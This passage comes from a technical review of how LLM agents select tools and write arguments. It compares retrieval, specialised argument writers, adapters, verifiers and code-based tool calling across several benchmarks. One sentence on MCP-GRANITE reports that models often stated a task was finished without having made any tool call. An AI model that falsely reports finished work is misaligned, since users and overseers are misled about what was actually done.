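The two strongest methods failed for different reasons. AnyTool usually found the tool that the request described but missed the tools that supplied its inputs, which was the main cause of 162 of its 241 incomplete sets. It also took about five minutes per request. COLT ranked 58% of the tools it missed between 17th and 50th, so a longer list would have included many of them.

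Zhang then gave COLT's tools to an agent on 60 tasks. The agent completed all 21 tasks for which it had every needed tool, but only 2 of the other 39. Some of those 39 tasks were hard, since the agent completed only 26 of them even with exactly the right tools. The missing tools appear to account for 24 of its 37 failures.

An agent can sometimes recover from a failed call by searching for tools again during the task. In *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026), if a call fails because an input is missing, the agent can describe that input and look for a tool that produces it.

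### Choosing the application first

An agent can choose in two stages, picking an application first and then one of its tools. This shortens the list as TaReD's tree of categories does, but with only two levels. Suppose an agent has 20 applications with 20 tools each, or 400 tools in total. It reads the 20 application descriptions, picks one application, and then reads the descriptions of its 20 tools, so it reads 40 descriptions instead of 400. But if it picks the wrong application, the right tool won't be among the 20 it can choose from.

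In the feature described in OpenAI's *Tool search*, developers sort functions into groups called namespaces, and the model first sees only each group's name and description. It then loads the groups it needs and calls a function from them. OpenAI advises developers to write clear descriptions and keep each group below ten functions. MCP-Zero's poor result in Zhang's test fits the advice about descriptions, since its retriever had only the names of the applications.

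*SING* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to 7,471 tools on 779 MCP servers. Its system first picks servers by comparing each one with the subtasks and with a summary of the whole request. Unlike Zhou and colleagues' optional line, the summary can restore a lost detail before the retriever narrows the list. The system also uses a graph that links tools to the goals they serve and to other tools that often appear with them.

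On MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks with real servers, an agent using SING completed 40.2% of tasks, compared with 34.0% for MCP-Zero and 65.2% for an agent given the right servers from the start. On MCP-Universe, SING scored 45.1%, higher than the 40.3% for the agent given the right servers, perhaps because other servers also had useful tools. SING and MCP-Zero differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't show how much the summary of the request contributed.

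### Letting the model search for tools

Anthropic's tool search lets Claude decide when to look for a tool and what to search for. It works as follows:

1. The developer marks most tools as "deferred", so that their schemas stay out of the prompt. Anthropic recommends always loading the three to five most common tools.
2. Claude searches with ordinary words or with a text pattern such as `.*weather.*`.
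3. The search returns up to five matching tools by default, and their schemas join the conversation.
4. Claude calls one of them or searches again.

If nothing matches, Claude gets an empty list, not an error, and has to infer that it should try other words. Both built-in kinds of search match words rather than meanings, so they can miss a tool just as BM25 missed the messaging tool. Developers can add their own embedding-based search and improve the tool descriptions. Anthropic gives "Execute order query" as an example of a bad description and prefers one that mentions customers, dates, order status and what the tool returns.

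In Anthropic's internal tests with large collections of tools, tool search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and that of Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe the tasks. The smaller gain for Opus 4.5 may mean that better models have less trouble with long lists of tools, though Opus 4.5 also had less room to improve. In one example, tool search reduced the initial prompt from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

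### Choosing from past runs

Agents often use tools in the same order. *AutoTool* (Jia and Li, 2026) examined 6,014 calls in ScienceWorld, a text game about scientific experiments, and found that `look_around` followed `go_to` 88.7% of the time. Predicting the next tool without knowing the earlier calls was about as hard as guessing among 11 equally likely tools (3.50 bits of entropy). Knowing the last two calls reduced that to about four (1.93 bits).

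AutoTool uses these patterns to skip some calls to the language model:

1. It looks up which tools followed the last two calls in earlier runs.
2. It gives each tool a score of (1 − α) × frequency + α × relevance, with α = 0.5. Relevance is the similarity between the agent's latest thought and the tool's description.
3. If the best score is high enough, it fills in the arguments from earlier calls or from what it knows about the current state, such as the agent's location.
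4. If the score is too low or an argument is missing, the language model makes the decision as usual.

To limit mistakes, AutoTool makes at most 30% of the calls and never two in a row. Jia and Li added it to ReAct and Reflexion agents that ran on Llama 4 Scout. The table gives results without and with AutoTool. Progress is the share of a task's subgoals that the agent reached.

| Test | ReAct, progress | ReAct, model calls | Reflexion, progress | Reflexion, model calls |
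|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 39.4% / 53.1% | 24.1 / 20.4 | 48.1% / 45.3% | 30.7 / 23.7 |
| ScienceWorld | 71.6% / 70.8% | 23.3 / 17.8 | 73.0% / 71.2% | 24.9 / 19.5 |
| Academic database | 90.1% / 89.5% | 7.6 / 6.3 | 91.7% / 92.3% | 8.9 / 7.1 |

Jia and Li report average reductions of 15–25% in model calls and 10–40% in tokens. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, but it rose for ReAct on ALFWorld. They attribute that gain to a separate recovery rule, which shows the agent its valid actions after repeated failures. The Reflexion agent didn't have this rule, and its progress on ALFWorld fell.

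A much simpler method did almost as well as AutoTool. On ScienceWorld with another model, Jia and Li tested a predictor that used only the frequency of short call sequences, with the same recovery rule. It reached 64.8% progress with 18.9 model calls, compared with 67.0% and 18.6 for AutoTool.

AutoTool's main weakness is filling in a tool's arguments. When it did this for the ReAct agent, only about 29% of the resulting calls worked on ALFWorld, compared with 50% on ScienceWorld and 74% on the academic database. In one game, the agent had to put a CD in a safe. While the agent was at a desk with the CD, AutoTool tried to put it in a drawer elsewhere. Since a wrong guess can do more harm outside a game, a cautious developer could restrict such predictions to tools that only read data.

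## Does a separate component for writing arguments make calls more accurate?

After an agent picks the right tool, it still has to write the arguments, and writing them was AutoTool's main weakness. Some developers give this job to a separate component with its own instructions or training. Calls became much more accurate in some experiments and less accurate in others, and the results differed in this way even between two versions of the same system.

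### Correct format, wrong values

*Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested argument writing by itself. Models received an instruction, the schema of the right tool and the outputs of earlier calls, and had to write only the arguments. In an audit of seven leading models, only 2.1% of the failed calls broke the schema. The others had the right format but at least one wrong value, so a component that only repaired the format would fix very few of these failures.

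Yu and colleagues give three reasons why the values are hard to get right:

- **Nesting:** a value may belong in a list inside an object inside another list.
- **Dependence on other arguments:** one networking tool needs a `NextHopId` only if `NextHopType` is `RouterInterface`. Such rules often appear only in the text of a description, where a program can't check them.
- **Dependence on earlier calls:** the value may sit deep in an earlier output that has dozens of fields.

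A single wrong value makes the whole call wrong. On a set of cloud-networking calls, a version of Qwen3-8B that Yu and colleagues had trained for this job reached an F1 of 79.8% for individual values but got only 33.1% of the calls entirely right. That is about the rate expected if every call had five values and each was independently right 80% of the time. Much larger models also have trouble. Without worked examples, Claude Opus 4.7 got 33.4% of calls right on NESTFUL, a benchmark in which calls use one another's outputs.

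### TUMS: different procedures for different tools

He and colleagues built TUMS on the idea that some tools' arguments are harder to write than others'. `GetValue` needs only a column name, while `SQLInterpreter` needs a whole database query. TUMS answers a question as follows:

1. The intent recogniser reads the question and decides which of ToolQA's eight datasets it is about. TUMS then adds a hint that names the dataset and lists the tools to choose from.
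2. The decomposer reads the question, the hint and the results so far. It writes one tool and one subtask.
3. The argument writer reads the subtask and a prompt for that tool, and writes the arguments.
4. The runtime makes the call and returns the result to the decomposer, which writes the next tool and subtask.
5. When the decomposer picks `Finish`, the argument writer's output becomes the final answer.

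TUMS therefore plans step by step, like ReAct. The same model does every job except running the calls, so the components differ only in their prompts and the information they receive. For the five calls of the Airbnb question, TUMS needs 11 model outputs (one from the recogniser and two for each call), while an ordinary loop needs five.

The argument writer's prompt sets out one of three procedures, depending on the tool:

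- **Direct:** for a simple tool with few arguments, it writes them straight away.
- **Parallel:** for a simple tool with many arguments, it deals with them in groups. To filter the flight table, it sorts the conditions into dates, cities and flight numbers, writes the filter for each group, and joins the filters.
- **Serial:** for a complex tool, it works through a series of steps.

Suppose the decomposer picks `SQLInterpreter` for the Airbnb question and writes the subtask "find the price of eight nights in 'Bright, modern room with panoramic window' in Maspeth". The serial procedure first writes the frame of the query, with gaps for the details:

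```
SELECT [nightly price] * [nights] FROM [listings]
WHERE [room's name] AND [neighbourhood]
```

It then matches the words of the subtask to columns and values. The nightly price is in the column `price`, the room's name belongs in `NAME`, and Maspeth is a value of `neighbourhood`. Finally, it puts the two together:

```
SELECT price * 8 FROM airbnb
WHERE NAME = 'Bright, modern room with panoramic window'
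  AND neighbourhood = 'Maspeth'
```

The middle step is meant to stop the model from inventing a plausible column such as `total_price`. The quotation marks also handle the comma in the room's name, which could otherwise break a `FilterDB` call.

The parallel procedure suits arguments that don't affect one another, such as a date and a city. *SimpleTool* (2026) takes this further and writes all the arguments of a call at the same time. It assumes that, given the question q and the tool u, each argument θᵢ is independent of the others:

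P(θ₁, …, θₖ | q, u) ≈ P(θ₁ | q, u) × … × P(θₖ | q, u)

On the benchmarks used, the method was at least as accurate as writing the arguments in order, so the assumption did no visible harm there. The assumption is riskier for a tool like the one with `NextHopType`, where the model needs the value of one argument to determine whether the call needs another.

### Results on ToolQA

He et al. compared TUMS with a ReAct agent that used the same model, Qwen1.5-72B. On easy questions, TUMS got 55.75% right on average and ReAct got 46.63%. On hard questions, TUMS averaged 16.45% and ReAct 10.92%.

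The paper's headline improvements of 19.6% and 50.6% are relative to ReAct's scores. On easy questions, TUMS scored 9.12 percentage points above ReAct's 46.63%, a relative gain of 19.6%. On hard questions, it scored 5.53 points above ReAct's 10.92%, a relative gain of 50.6%, but still got more than four out of five questions wrong.

The average also hides large differences between the datasets:

| Hard questions | ReAct | TUMS |
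|---|---|---|
| Flight | 11.0% | 6.0% |
| Coffee | 28.5% | 36.2% |
| Yelp | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Airbnb | 10.0% | 7.0% |
| DBLP | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| SciREX | 1.0% | 14.0% |
| Agenda | 0.0% | 0.0% |

More than half of the net gain comes from Yelp. TUMS scored five points lower than ReAct on Flight and three points lower on Airbnb, although He and colleagues designed the parallel and serial procedures for tables of this kind. With 100 questions in each, these losses could be due to chance. He and colleagues attribute them to planning, since an argument writer can't fix a call that shouldn't be in the plan, and they tried to improve planning with a hint to prefer shorter routes.

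On easy questions, scores rose from 65% to about 76% across the four table datasets and from 40% to 60% on the diary questions in Agenda. Scores on the maths problems barely changed (49% to 50%), as one would expect, since these need little more than a calculator.

### What produced the gain?

He and colleagues also tested a version of TUMS that used one general prompt to write the arguments for every tool. It kept the recogniser, the decomposer and the separate argument writer, but always wrote the arguments directly. It got about 19.9% of questions right. Over all 1,530 questions, ReAct, which has no separate argument writer, got 29.9% right, and the full TUMS got about 37%. So moving the arguments to a separate component did not produce the gain by itself.

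The specialised prompts clearly mattered, but it is unclear which part of them helped, because the general prompt lacks both the parallel and serial procedures and any instructions for the particular tool. A tool's own prompt can supply column names, for example. The argument writer never receives the output of `LoadDB`, which lists them, so it has to get them from the subtask or its prompt. If the prompts contain this kind of knowledge about ToolQA's tables, a ReAct agent with the same instructions might improve just as much, but He and colleagues did not test one.

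The recogniser also makes the comparison less fair. For a question about flights, its hint names the dataset to use and lists five tools and `Finish`, while the ReAct agent has to choose among all 13. The hint should prevent selection errors, such as searching the diary to answer an Airbnb question, but it doesn't improve the arguments. He and colleagues credit the recogniser with a marked improvement. Part of TUMS's lead is therefore due to better tool selection.

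The TUMS paper defends the system's complexity on grounds of efficiency. With the recogniser, TUMS produced more model outputs in total but the fewest per correct answer.

### AgentFlux: different weights for different jobs

The components of TUMS share one set of weights. Kadekodi, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AgentFlux*, gave each job its own, so that a small model on a personal computer could use tools without sending private files to a provider. They did this with adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, an adapter replaces it with

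W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and columns and an inner width of 16, the adapter has 128,000 weights and the original 16 million. A computer can therefore store many adapters and switch between them quickly.

AgentFlux has one adapter for choosing a tool within each application and another for writing the arguments of each tool. For every call:

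1. The base model, without an adapter, picks an application, such as the file system or Notion (a program for notes and documents).
2. The runtime loads that application's selection adapter, and the model writes a tool's name.
3. The runtime loads that tool's argument adapter, and the model writes the arguments.
4. The runtime makes the call and adds the result to the history.

The loop ends when the selection adapter writes "summarize" instead of a tool's name. Unlike the argument writer in TUMS, every argument adapter works from the whole history, including the user's request and all earlier results.

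For the training data, GPT-5-mini wrote 1,000 requests for each tool and then carried them out. Let h be the history, u the tool and θ the arguments. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the recorded call as probable as possible, which means minimising

−log P(u, θ | h) = −log P(u | h) − log P(θ | h, u)

A single adapter has to reduce both terms on the right. Kadekodi and colleagues instead trained the selection adapter only on the first term, by counting only errors in the tool's name, and the argument adapters only on the second, by counting only errors in the arguments. They argue that the two jobs differ because selection is a choice from a fixed list, while arguments are structured text. A single adapter could also end up learning mostly about arguments, because a tool's name is only a few tokens long and its arguments may be dozens.

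They tested each addition on 50 file-system tasks from MCP-Bench, starting with the base model, Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Base model, choosing among all 30 tools | 10.4% |
| Application first, then tool | 16% |
| The same, with one adapter trained on whole calls | 39% |
| The same, with separate adapters trained on the same data | 61.5% |

Separate training thus scored 22.5 points higher than joint training. With 50 tasks, the standard error of each score could be as high as seven points, so the benefit is probably real but its size is uncertain. Kadekodi and colleagues report this comparison only for the file system. On the other two applications, they compared the finished system with the base model. The finished system scored 43.2% against the base model's 19.2% on monday.com, a project-management program, and 71.8% against 33.4% on Notion.

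The separate version also had more weights to train. It used 13 adapters, one for selection and one for each of the file system's 12 tools, while the joint version used one. A fairer test would give the joint version an adapter as large as all 13 together. The comparison also lacks a version with one adapter for selection and another for the arguments of all the tools. Without that version, one can't tell whether the gain came from better arguments at all.

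### How much better arguments are worth

Before training anything, Kadekodi and colleagues measured how much each decision was holding the small model back. They had one model choose the tool and another write the arguments, on the same 50 tasks:

| Chooses the tool | Writes the arguments | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B | 16.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 28.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.8% |
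| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 88.5% |

Tool selection was the bigger problem for this model. Better selection added 44.8 points, while better arguments added 12.8. Once the tools were right, better arguments added 27.7 points, raising the score from 60.8% to 88.5%. Correct arguments don't help if the tool is wrong, so a developer who improves only the arguments of a weak agent may see little benefit until selection improves too.

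Another model, GPT-5, uses the request, a record of the file system's actual contents and the raw tool outputs to identify which outputs the task required. The score is the share of these that the agent obtained. The record reduces the judge's guesswork, but the score doesn't measure whether the agent answered the question, because the judge isn't given a final answer. The score also ignores unnecessary calls, so an agent that read every file in a folder could get full marks for a task that needed only one. Kadekodi and colleagues also left out tasks that write to files or databases, where a wrong argument can do the most damage.

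Separate adapters use little extra memory. AgentFlux takes up 18 GB and the base model 14 GB. Adding tools is the bigger drawback, because each new tool needs its own argument adapter and the application's selection adapter has to be trained on it as well. The whole process, from generating the data to loading the adapters, took less than ten hours, and Kadekodi and colleagues point out that established applications rarely add tools. This approach is reasonable for a file system, but it would be very poorly suited to an agent that finds unfamiliar tools during a task. TUMS would need only a new prompt to handle a new tool.

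Instructions could not replace the training for this small model. When the requests named the tools and arguments explicitly, Qwen-2.5-7B's score rose only from 16% to 22% (or 25.8% in another table of the same paper).

### An earlier system that learned worse calls

Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Small LLMs Are Weak Tool Learners*, had already trained separate models, with a less encouraging result. Their system, α-UMi, uses three copies of Llama 2 as a planner, a caller and a summariser. The planner reads the history, writes a short rationale and decides whether to make another call, answer or give up. The caller gets the user's request and the full history as well as the rationale, and writes the tool's name and arguments. The summariser writes the answer.

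In the first of two training methods, each of the three models learned only its own job from the start. In the second, one model first learned the whole task, and three copies of it were then each trained further on their own job. The table gives results on ToolBench for models with 7 billion parameters, using tools they had seen in training.

| Training | Right decision to call, answer or give up | Right tool | F1 for arguments |
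|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everything | 81.9% | 53.3% | 45.6% |
| Three models, separate from the start | 87.5% | 45.1% | 38.0% |
| Three models, whole task first | 88.9% | 58.9% | 52.2% |

When the planner and caller were trained separately from the start, the planner made better decisions than the single model, but the caller wrote worse calls. Shen and colleagues conclude that the models need to learn the whole task before they specialise. Extra training probably doesn't explain why the second method worked, because the single model had almost stopped improving by the time separate training of the copies began.

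AgentFlux trained its adapters separately from the start and still did much better than with joint training. One possible reason is that its newer base model could already make tool calls. Llama 2 may have had to learn this from the training data, and training on only one part of the task would have given it less to learn from. The two systems also split the work at different points, since α-UMi's caller both picks the tool and writes its arguments. Its results are therefore better evidence about separating planning from calling than about separating tool selection from argument writing.

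The scores measure how closely each step matches a solution by ChatGPT, so a model can lose marks for a valid alternative. α-UMi needs three times the storage of a single model and about 1.3 times the computation for training, but it answers about as quickly because its three models together generate no more text than a single model would.

### Checking the arguments

A second component can also check arguments after the first has written them. *TOOLVERIFIER* (Mekala, Weston and colleagues, 2024) does this with two versions of Llama 2 70B. After the agent has chosen a tool, each version writes a full set of arguments. For each parameter, the system then turns the two values into a multiple-choice question, which one of the models answers using the user's request and the parameter's description. The system chooses between the two most likely tools in a similar way.

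The test used 420 requests about weather, cat pictures, homes and travel bookings, with 17 tools to choose from. A call counted as correct if it returned the same response as the reference call.

| Method | Right calls |
|---|---|
| Tool and arguments in one step | 58.8% |
| Tool first, then arguments | 67.6% |
| The same, with a model trained to select tools | 81.4% |
| The same, with a check on the tool | 83.6% |
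| The same, with a check on the arguments | 87.1% |
| The same, with both checks | 89.5% |

The gain in the first two rows may not come from separation alone, because the one-step prompt had room for only one example of each tool, while the two-step method could show three examples of the tool it had chosen. Most of the gain came from travel bookings, where the share of correct calls rose from 7.5% to 34.2%. On cat pictures, the share fell from 83% to 78%.

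The check on arguments is more convincing because it left the tools and the first set of arguments unchanged. It added 5.7 points and helped most with cat pictures, where accuracy rose from 82% to 96%. It couldn't help when neither model had found the right value. Some of the remaining mistakes were well-formed values that made no sense. In 5 of the 19 failed bookings, the user had given only a maximum budget and the system used it as the minimum price, which should have been zero. Mekala and colleagues tested only requests that needed a single call, so no argument had to come from an earlier result.

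Yu and colleagues checked values without a second model. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to use the model's internal activations just before it writes a value to predict whether the value will be correct. Given a correct value and an incorrect one chosen at random, the probe scores the correct one higher 98.6% of the time. The model can also write several versions of a call, and the probe then helps to choose among them or combine them. For a trained Qwen3-14B, this raised the share of entirely correct networking calls from 35.8% to 44.4%. But a probe works well only for the model, kind of data and sampling settings it was trained on, so each new domain needs its own.

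### When the argument writer sees only the subtask

The handover to a separate argument writer can lose a date or a name from the original question. Suppose a user asks how late an invented flight, XY204 from Denver to Boston, left on 12 January 2022. In a system like TUMS, the decomposer picks `FilterDB` and writes the subtask "find flight XY204 from Denver to Boston". The argument writer looks for dates, cities and flight numbers, finds no date, and writes the first of these calls. With the original question, it could have written the second:

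```
FilterDB[flight=XY204, origin=DEN, destination=BOS]
FilterDB[flight=XY204, origin=DEN, destination=BOS, date=2022-01-12]
```

If the flight runs every day, the first call returns a row for each day in the table. `GetValue` then returns a list of delays, and the agent may report the wrong one even though no call failed and the arguments match the subtask. The decomposer still has the question, so it might filter out the extra rows, but nothing guarantees that it will.

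The decomposer can avoid this by putting every necessary value into the subtask. But then it has already determined the arguments, and the argument writer only translates them into the tool's notation. This can still be useful for SQL. For simpler tools, Yu and colleagues' audit suggests that strong models need little help with the format.

Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, measured how often such details go missing. Their benchmark tests whether models can build working agents for businesses. In their own set-up, one component handles the conversation with the customer and plans the work, and another writes the code from the first one's instructions. The first component had the name of the field in which attached documents would arrive, `file_data`, but in one case it passed on only that the input might include "files". The resulting code looked for the document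 under `content`, `data` and `b64`, and never found it.

Of the 292 agents built this way, 29 (9.9%) had lost the name of this field at the handover. Among the tasks with attachments, the share was 23%. The true rate of lost details is probably higher, because Srivastava and colleagues could count only exact field names. They also ran three of the models in ordinary coding programs, where the same agent reads the specification and writes the code, and none of those agents failed to read an attachment.

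Stronger models dropped the name less often. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never dropped it in 18 attempts each, while GPT-5.5 dropped it in 4 and the smaller GPT-OSS-120B in 8. The output was code for an agent rather than the arguments of one call, but the mistake is the same. The planner had a detail that the next component needed but left it out of a summary.

A planner can also add a false detail. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) had one model split a list of questions among copies of itself, each with its own search tool. In one example, the user wanted the release years of several titles, including *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 asked its copy for the release year of the Lord Huron song with the same title. The copy answered 2015, which is correct for the song but not for the novel.

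A single agent can make the same assumption, but it sees both the original list and the search results, so it is more likely to correct itself. On facts older than the models' training data, single agents and those that had to delegate both averaged 77%. On newer facts, single agents averaged 75% and delegating agents 66%. Information was also lost on the way back, because the planning model saw only the final answers of its copies and not, for example, that a website had failed to open.

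The simplest remedy is to send the original question with every subtask, which would add only a sentence to the prompt in the flight example. This isn't enough when a value comes from an earlier call, like the price in the Airbnb example. AgentFlux and α-UMi pass on the whole history, which makes the prompts long again. Having the runtime insert the result, as it does with ReWOO's placeholders, keeps the prompts shorter. Exact names are safest if no model has to repeat them, and Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the second component the specification itself as a file.

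Stojanovska et al. told the copies to report failed searches, but this helped only a little. He et al. did not test a version of TUMS whose argument writer also reads the question, so it is unclear how many of TUMS's wrong answers were due to details the decomposer left out.

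## Should an agent have many narrow tools or a few broad ones?

The difficulty of writing a tool's arguments depends partly on how much the tool does. A narrow tool such as `GetValue` performs one operation and needs few arguments, but the agent has to make more calls and choose from a longer list of tools. A broad tool such as `SQLInterpreter` can answer the whole Airbnb question in one call. The agent makes fewer choices, but it has to write a complete query and gets no intermediate results to check.

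### When one query beats four calls

Suppose each narrow call in the Airbnb question succeeds 95% of the time. The four calls before `Finish` then all succeed with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. A single SQL query that returns the price of eight nights is better only if it is right more than 81% of the time. If the query fetches only the nightly price and a separate call does the multiplication, the query has to be right more than 86% of the time.

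The table shows this break-even point for other cases.

| Success per narrow call | Replaces 2 calls | Replaces 4 calls | Replaces 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% |

A fairly unreliable broad tool can still be better than a long chain of unreliable narrow calls, but it has to be very reliable to improve on a few calls that rarely fail.

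The single query removes three of the four tool choices, but it leaves most of the difficult decisions. The agent still needs the right table, the room's name, the neighbourhood, the price column and the number of nights. If it picks the right tool 98% of the time, it would get all three of the removed tool choices right with probability 0.98³, or about 0.94. So if the arguments are otherwise equally hard, the single query is better only when SQL itself (the syntax, and guessing column names that `LoadDB` would have listed) causes errors less than about 6% of the time.

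If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors on the narrow route, its success per call rises to 97.5% and all four calls succeed about 90% of the time, so the broad route must be even more reliable to match it. The agent can also retry a query with a syntax error, because the database returns an error message, but a query that reads the wrong column returns a number with no warning.

He and colleagues tried steering TUMS, their system with a separate argument writer, towards the shorter route. Their hint for table questions suggested `SQLInterpreter` first and the narrow tools as an alternative. With such hints, TUMS answered 40.13% of all ToolQA questions correctly, compared with 29.93% for ReAct, but the two agents also differed in how they wrote arguments and in how many tools they had to choose from. Without the preference for SQL, TUMS got 37.4%, so the preference added about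 2.7 points of the ten-point gap.

Even those 2.7 points don't show how SQL compares with narrow tools, because the agent could use either on any question. A direct test would give an agent the same question with different tools. *Live API-Bench* (2025) would suit this test because it takes questions that already have an SQL query and makes them answerable through a sequence of API calls or a single endpoint.

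### The same functions as ten tools, four, two or one

A tool can be broad because it does more work per call, as SQL does, or because it puts several operations under one name and uses an `action` parameter to tell them apart. With the second kind, an agent may need just as many calls as with separate tools. It also has just as many options, but chooses between them when it writes the arguments.

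*MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) offers the same functions at four levels of granularity, which include both kinds of broad tool. It has 81 scenarios in nine domains, including farming, healthcare and warehouses. In one, the user wants to secure a house for the night by setting the living room to night mode, locking the doors, recording with the cameras, checking the front door and adding an alarm rule.

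| Tools | How they divide the work | Examples for the house | Calls needed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | One tool per operation | `set_device`, `read_sensor` | 8 |
| 4 | One tool per type of task | `set_room_mode`, `manage_automation` | 3 |
| 2 | One tool reads, the other makes changes | `smart_home_query`, `smart_home_control` | 5 |
| 1 | One tool does everything | `smart_home` | 5 |

Paschalides and colleagues ran nine models on a local computer, three times on every scenario at every level, for a total of 8,748 trials. The user's request and the program behind the tools stayed the same. A task counted as complete if the final state and output met the scenario's goal.

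| Tools | Tasks completed | F1 for tools | Argument accuracy | Runs without any call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 42% | 0.59 | 0.20 | 10.2% |
| 4 | 49% | 0.66 | 0.40 | 10.7% |
| 2 | 42% | 0.71 | 0.38 | 14.6% |
| 1 | 36% | 0.63 | 0.26 | 28.2% |

A set of four tools did best overall and for eight of the nine models. The gains given in the abstract, 16.4% over the narrowest tools and 33.6% over the single tool, are relative and equal about 7 and 12 percentage points.

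Some of the doubling in argument accuracy probably comes from needing fewer calls. The measure counts every argument of a missing call as wrong, and the models made only about 2.4 calls per scenario on average. In the house example, an agent that makes two perfect calls and then stops has made a quarter of the necessary calls with the narrow tools but two thirds of them with the four-tool set, so its argument accuracy would be much higher with the four-tool set.

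For the same reason, the experiment can't show that four is a good number of tools. The four-tool set has a shorter list than the narrowest one, but its tools also do more per call. Comparing two tools with one shows more clearly the effect of merging tools without reducing the work, at least in the house example, where both levels need five calls. When two tools were merged into one, completion fell from 42% to 36%, and the share of runs without a call almost doubled. In many of those runs, the model's output stated that the task was finished. In others, the model used a tool name from its training that didn't exist on the server.

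Choosing the right tool isn't enough. F1 scores were highest with two tools, where the choice is easy, but the agents completed no more tasks than with the narrowest set.

Paschalides and colleagues also conclude that tool design can matter more than model size, because Llama 3.2 (3.2 billion parameters) with four tools beat GPT-OSS (20.9 billion) with less suitable tools. This is weak evidence, because Llama also won when both models had the four better tools, completing 61% of tasks to GPT-OSS's 44%. GPT-OSS did badly mainly because 55.6% of its runs ended in errors, mostly malformed calls.

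All nine models were small enough to run on one graphics card with 16 GB of memory, and most had their weights compressed to 4 bits. Having four tools instead of ten might make little difference to a leading model, and Paschalides and colleagues accept that large hosted models often work adequately without careful tool design. The servers were also simulations with fixed test data. On real devices, a broad tool can fail halfway through and leave some doors locked and others open, which is harder to fix than the failure of one narrow call.

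### Grouping narrow calls in code

An agent can keep its narrow tools and still do a lot of work in one step if it writes a short program that calls them. For the Airbnb question, such a program could look like this, in simplified notation:

```
call_tool("LoadDB", "airbnb")
call_tool("FilterDB", "NAME=Bright, modern room with panoramic window, "
                      "neighbourhood=Maspeth")
price = call_tool("GetValue", "price")
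result = float(price) * 8
```

The runtime executes the whole program and returns only `result`, which is 960. The model writes one output instead of four and doesn't have to copy the 120 from an observation into the next call. But every line still has to be right, so errors can still accumulate when the calls are grouped. As with any plan written up front, the model needs the column names in advance, and it wouldn't detect the mistake if the program read the wrong column.

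CodeAct (2024) used code in place of structured calls. *HyperTool* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write blocks of code that call existing tools through their ordinary schemas. In one example, the agent must find the café in Singapore whose driving time from one apartment building is closest to its walking time from another. An agent that makes its calls one at a time requests the driving times, then the walking times, and compares the two long lists in its own text. With HyperTool, a single block requests both lists, calculates the difference for every café and returns the cafés in order, starting with the one whose times differ by only 158 seconds.

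The test used four of the domains in MCP-Universe, the benchmark with live tools and answers that programs check.

| Set-up | Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call at a time | None | 9.93% | 15.69% |
| CodeAct | None | 20.92% | 25.49% |
| ReAct | Yes | 20.92% | 24.18% |
| HyperTool | Yes | 33.33% | 35.29% |

The jump from 9.93% to 33.33% combines a new interface with new training. The ReAct row separates the two, because that model was trained on the same tasks, with the same teacher model and filtering. For Qwen3-8B, training with ordinary calls added 11.0 points, and switching to code blocks added another 12.4. For Qwen3-32B, the two steps added 8.5 and 11.1 points. A little over half of each gain therefore came with the change of interface. CodeAct without training did about as well as ReAct with training, which also suggests that the interface matters.

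The two trained agents did not have quite the same limits. An ordinary call could run for up to two minutes, while a HyperTool block could run for up to ten hours. Both agents could make 50 calls, but a block seems to have counted as one call however many tools it used. With Qwen3-8B, HyperTool ran an average of 47.6 tools per task in 20.8 blocks, while ReAct ran an average of 26.9. Some of HyperTool's advantage may come from this extra room to run tools, though creating that room is also the purpose of the method.

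The gain from HyperTool varied a lot with the kind of task. The percentages are consistent with a test of 153 tasks, of which the trained Qwen3-8B completed 51 with HyperTool and 32 with ReAct. Twelve of the 19 additional tasks were in financial analysis, where the agent has to fetch, filter and combine numbers, and HyperTool used 78% fewer tokens in that category. Only one of the additional tasks was in web search, where HyperTool used 60% more tokens.

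With HyperTool, failures from wrong tool choices disappeared, but the share of failures in which the agent answered too early rose from 29.8% to 54.9%. Part of that rise is due to HyperTool having fewer failures in total, but the number of premature answers also increased. Du and colleagues suspect that a short, tidy result makes the model overconfident, so it skips needed checks.

### Programmatic tool calling

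Anthropic sells a version of the same idea. According to Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, a guide for developers, it works as follows:

1. The developer marks which tools Claude may call from code.
2. Claude writes a Python program that uses these tools as functions, with loops and conditions where necessary.
3. The program runs in an isolated container, so that faulty or malicious code can do less damage.
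4. Whenever the program calls a tool, it pauses until the developer's software sends back the result.
5. When the program ends, Claude receives its final output but not the intermediate results.

In the guide's example, Claude has to find out which of 20 employees have exceeded their spending limits. With ordinary tool calls, this takes 20 rounds with the model and puts thousands of expense items into its input. A program can look up all 20 employees in a loop and return only the names of those over the limit.

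Anthropic reports mixed results from its internal tests of programmatic tool calling. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, it cut input tokens by about 38% and left accuracy unchanged. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with only one or two calls per turn, it left scores unchanged and raised the cost by about 8%. On two benchmarks of difficult web research, adding it to basic search tools improved performance by 11% on average and used 24% fewer input tokens.

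The research result seems to conflict with HyperTool's small gain in web search. A likely explanation is that Anthropic's agent used code mainly to discard irrelevant text before Claude read the rest. Claude could still choose each new query after seeing the last one's results. Anthropic advises against programmatic calling when every call depends on the model's reasoning about the previous result.

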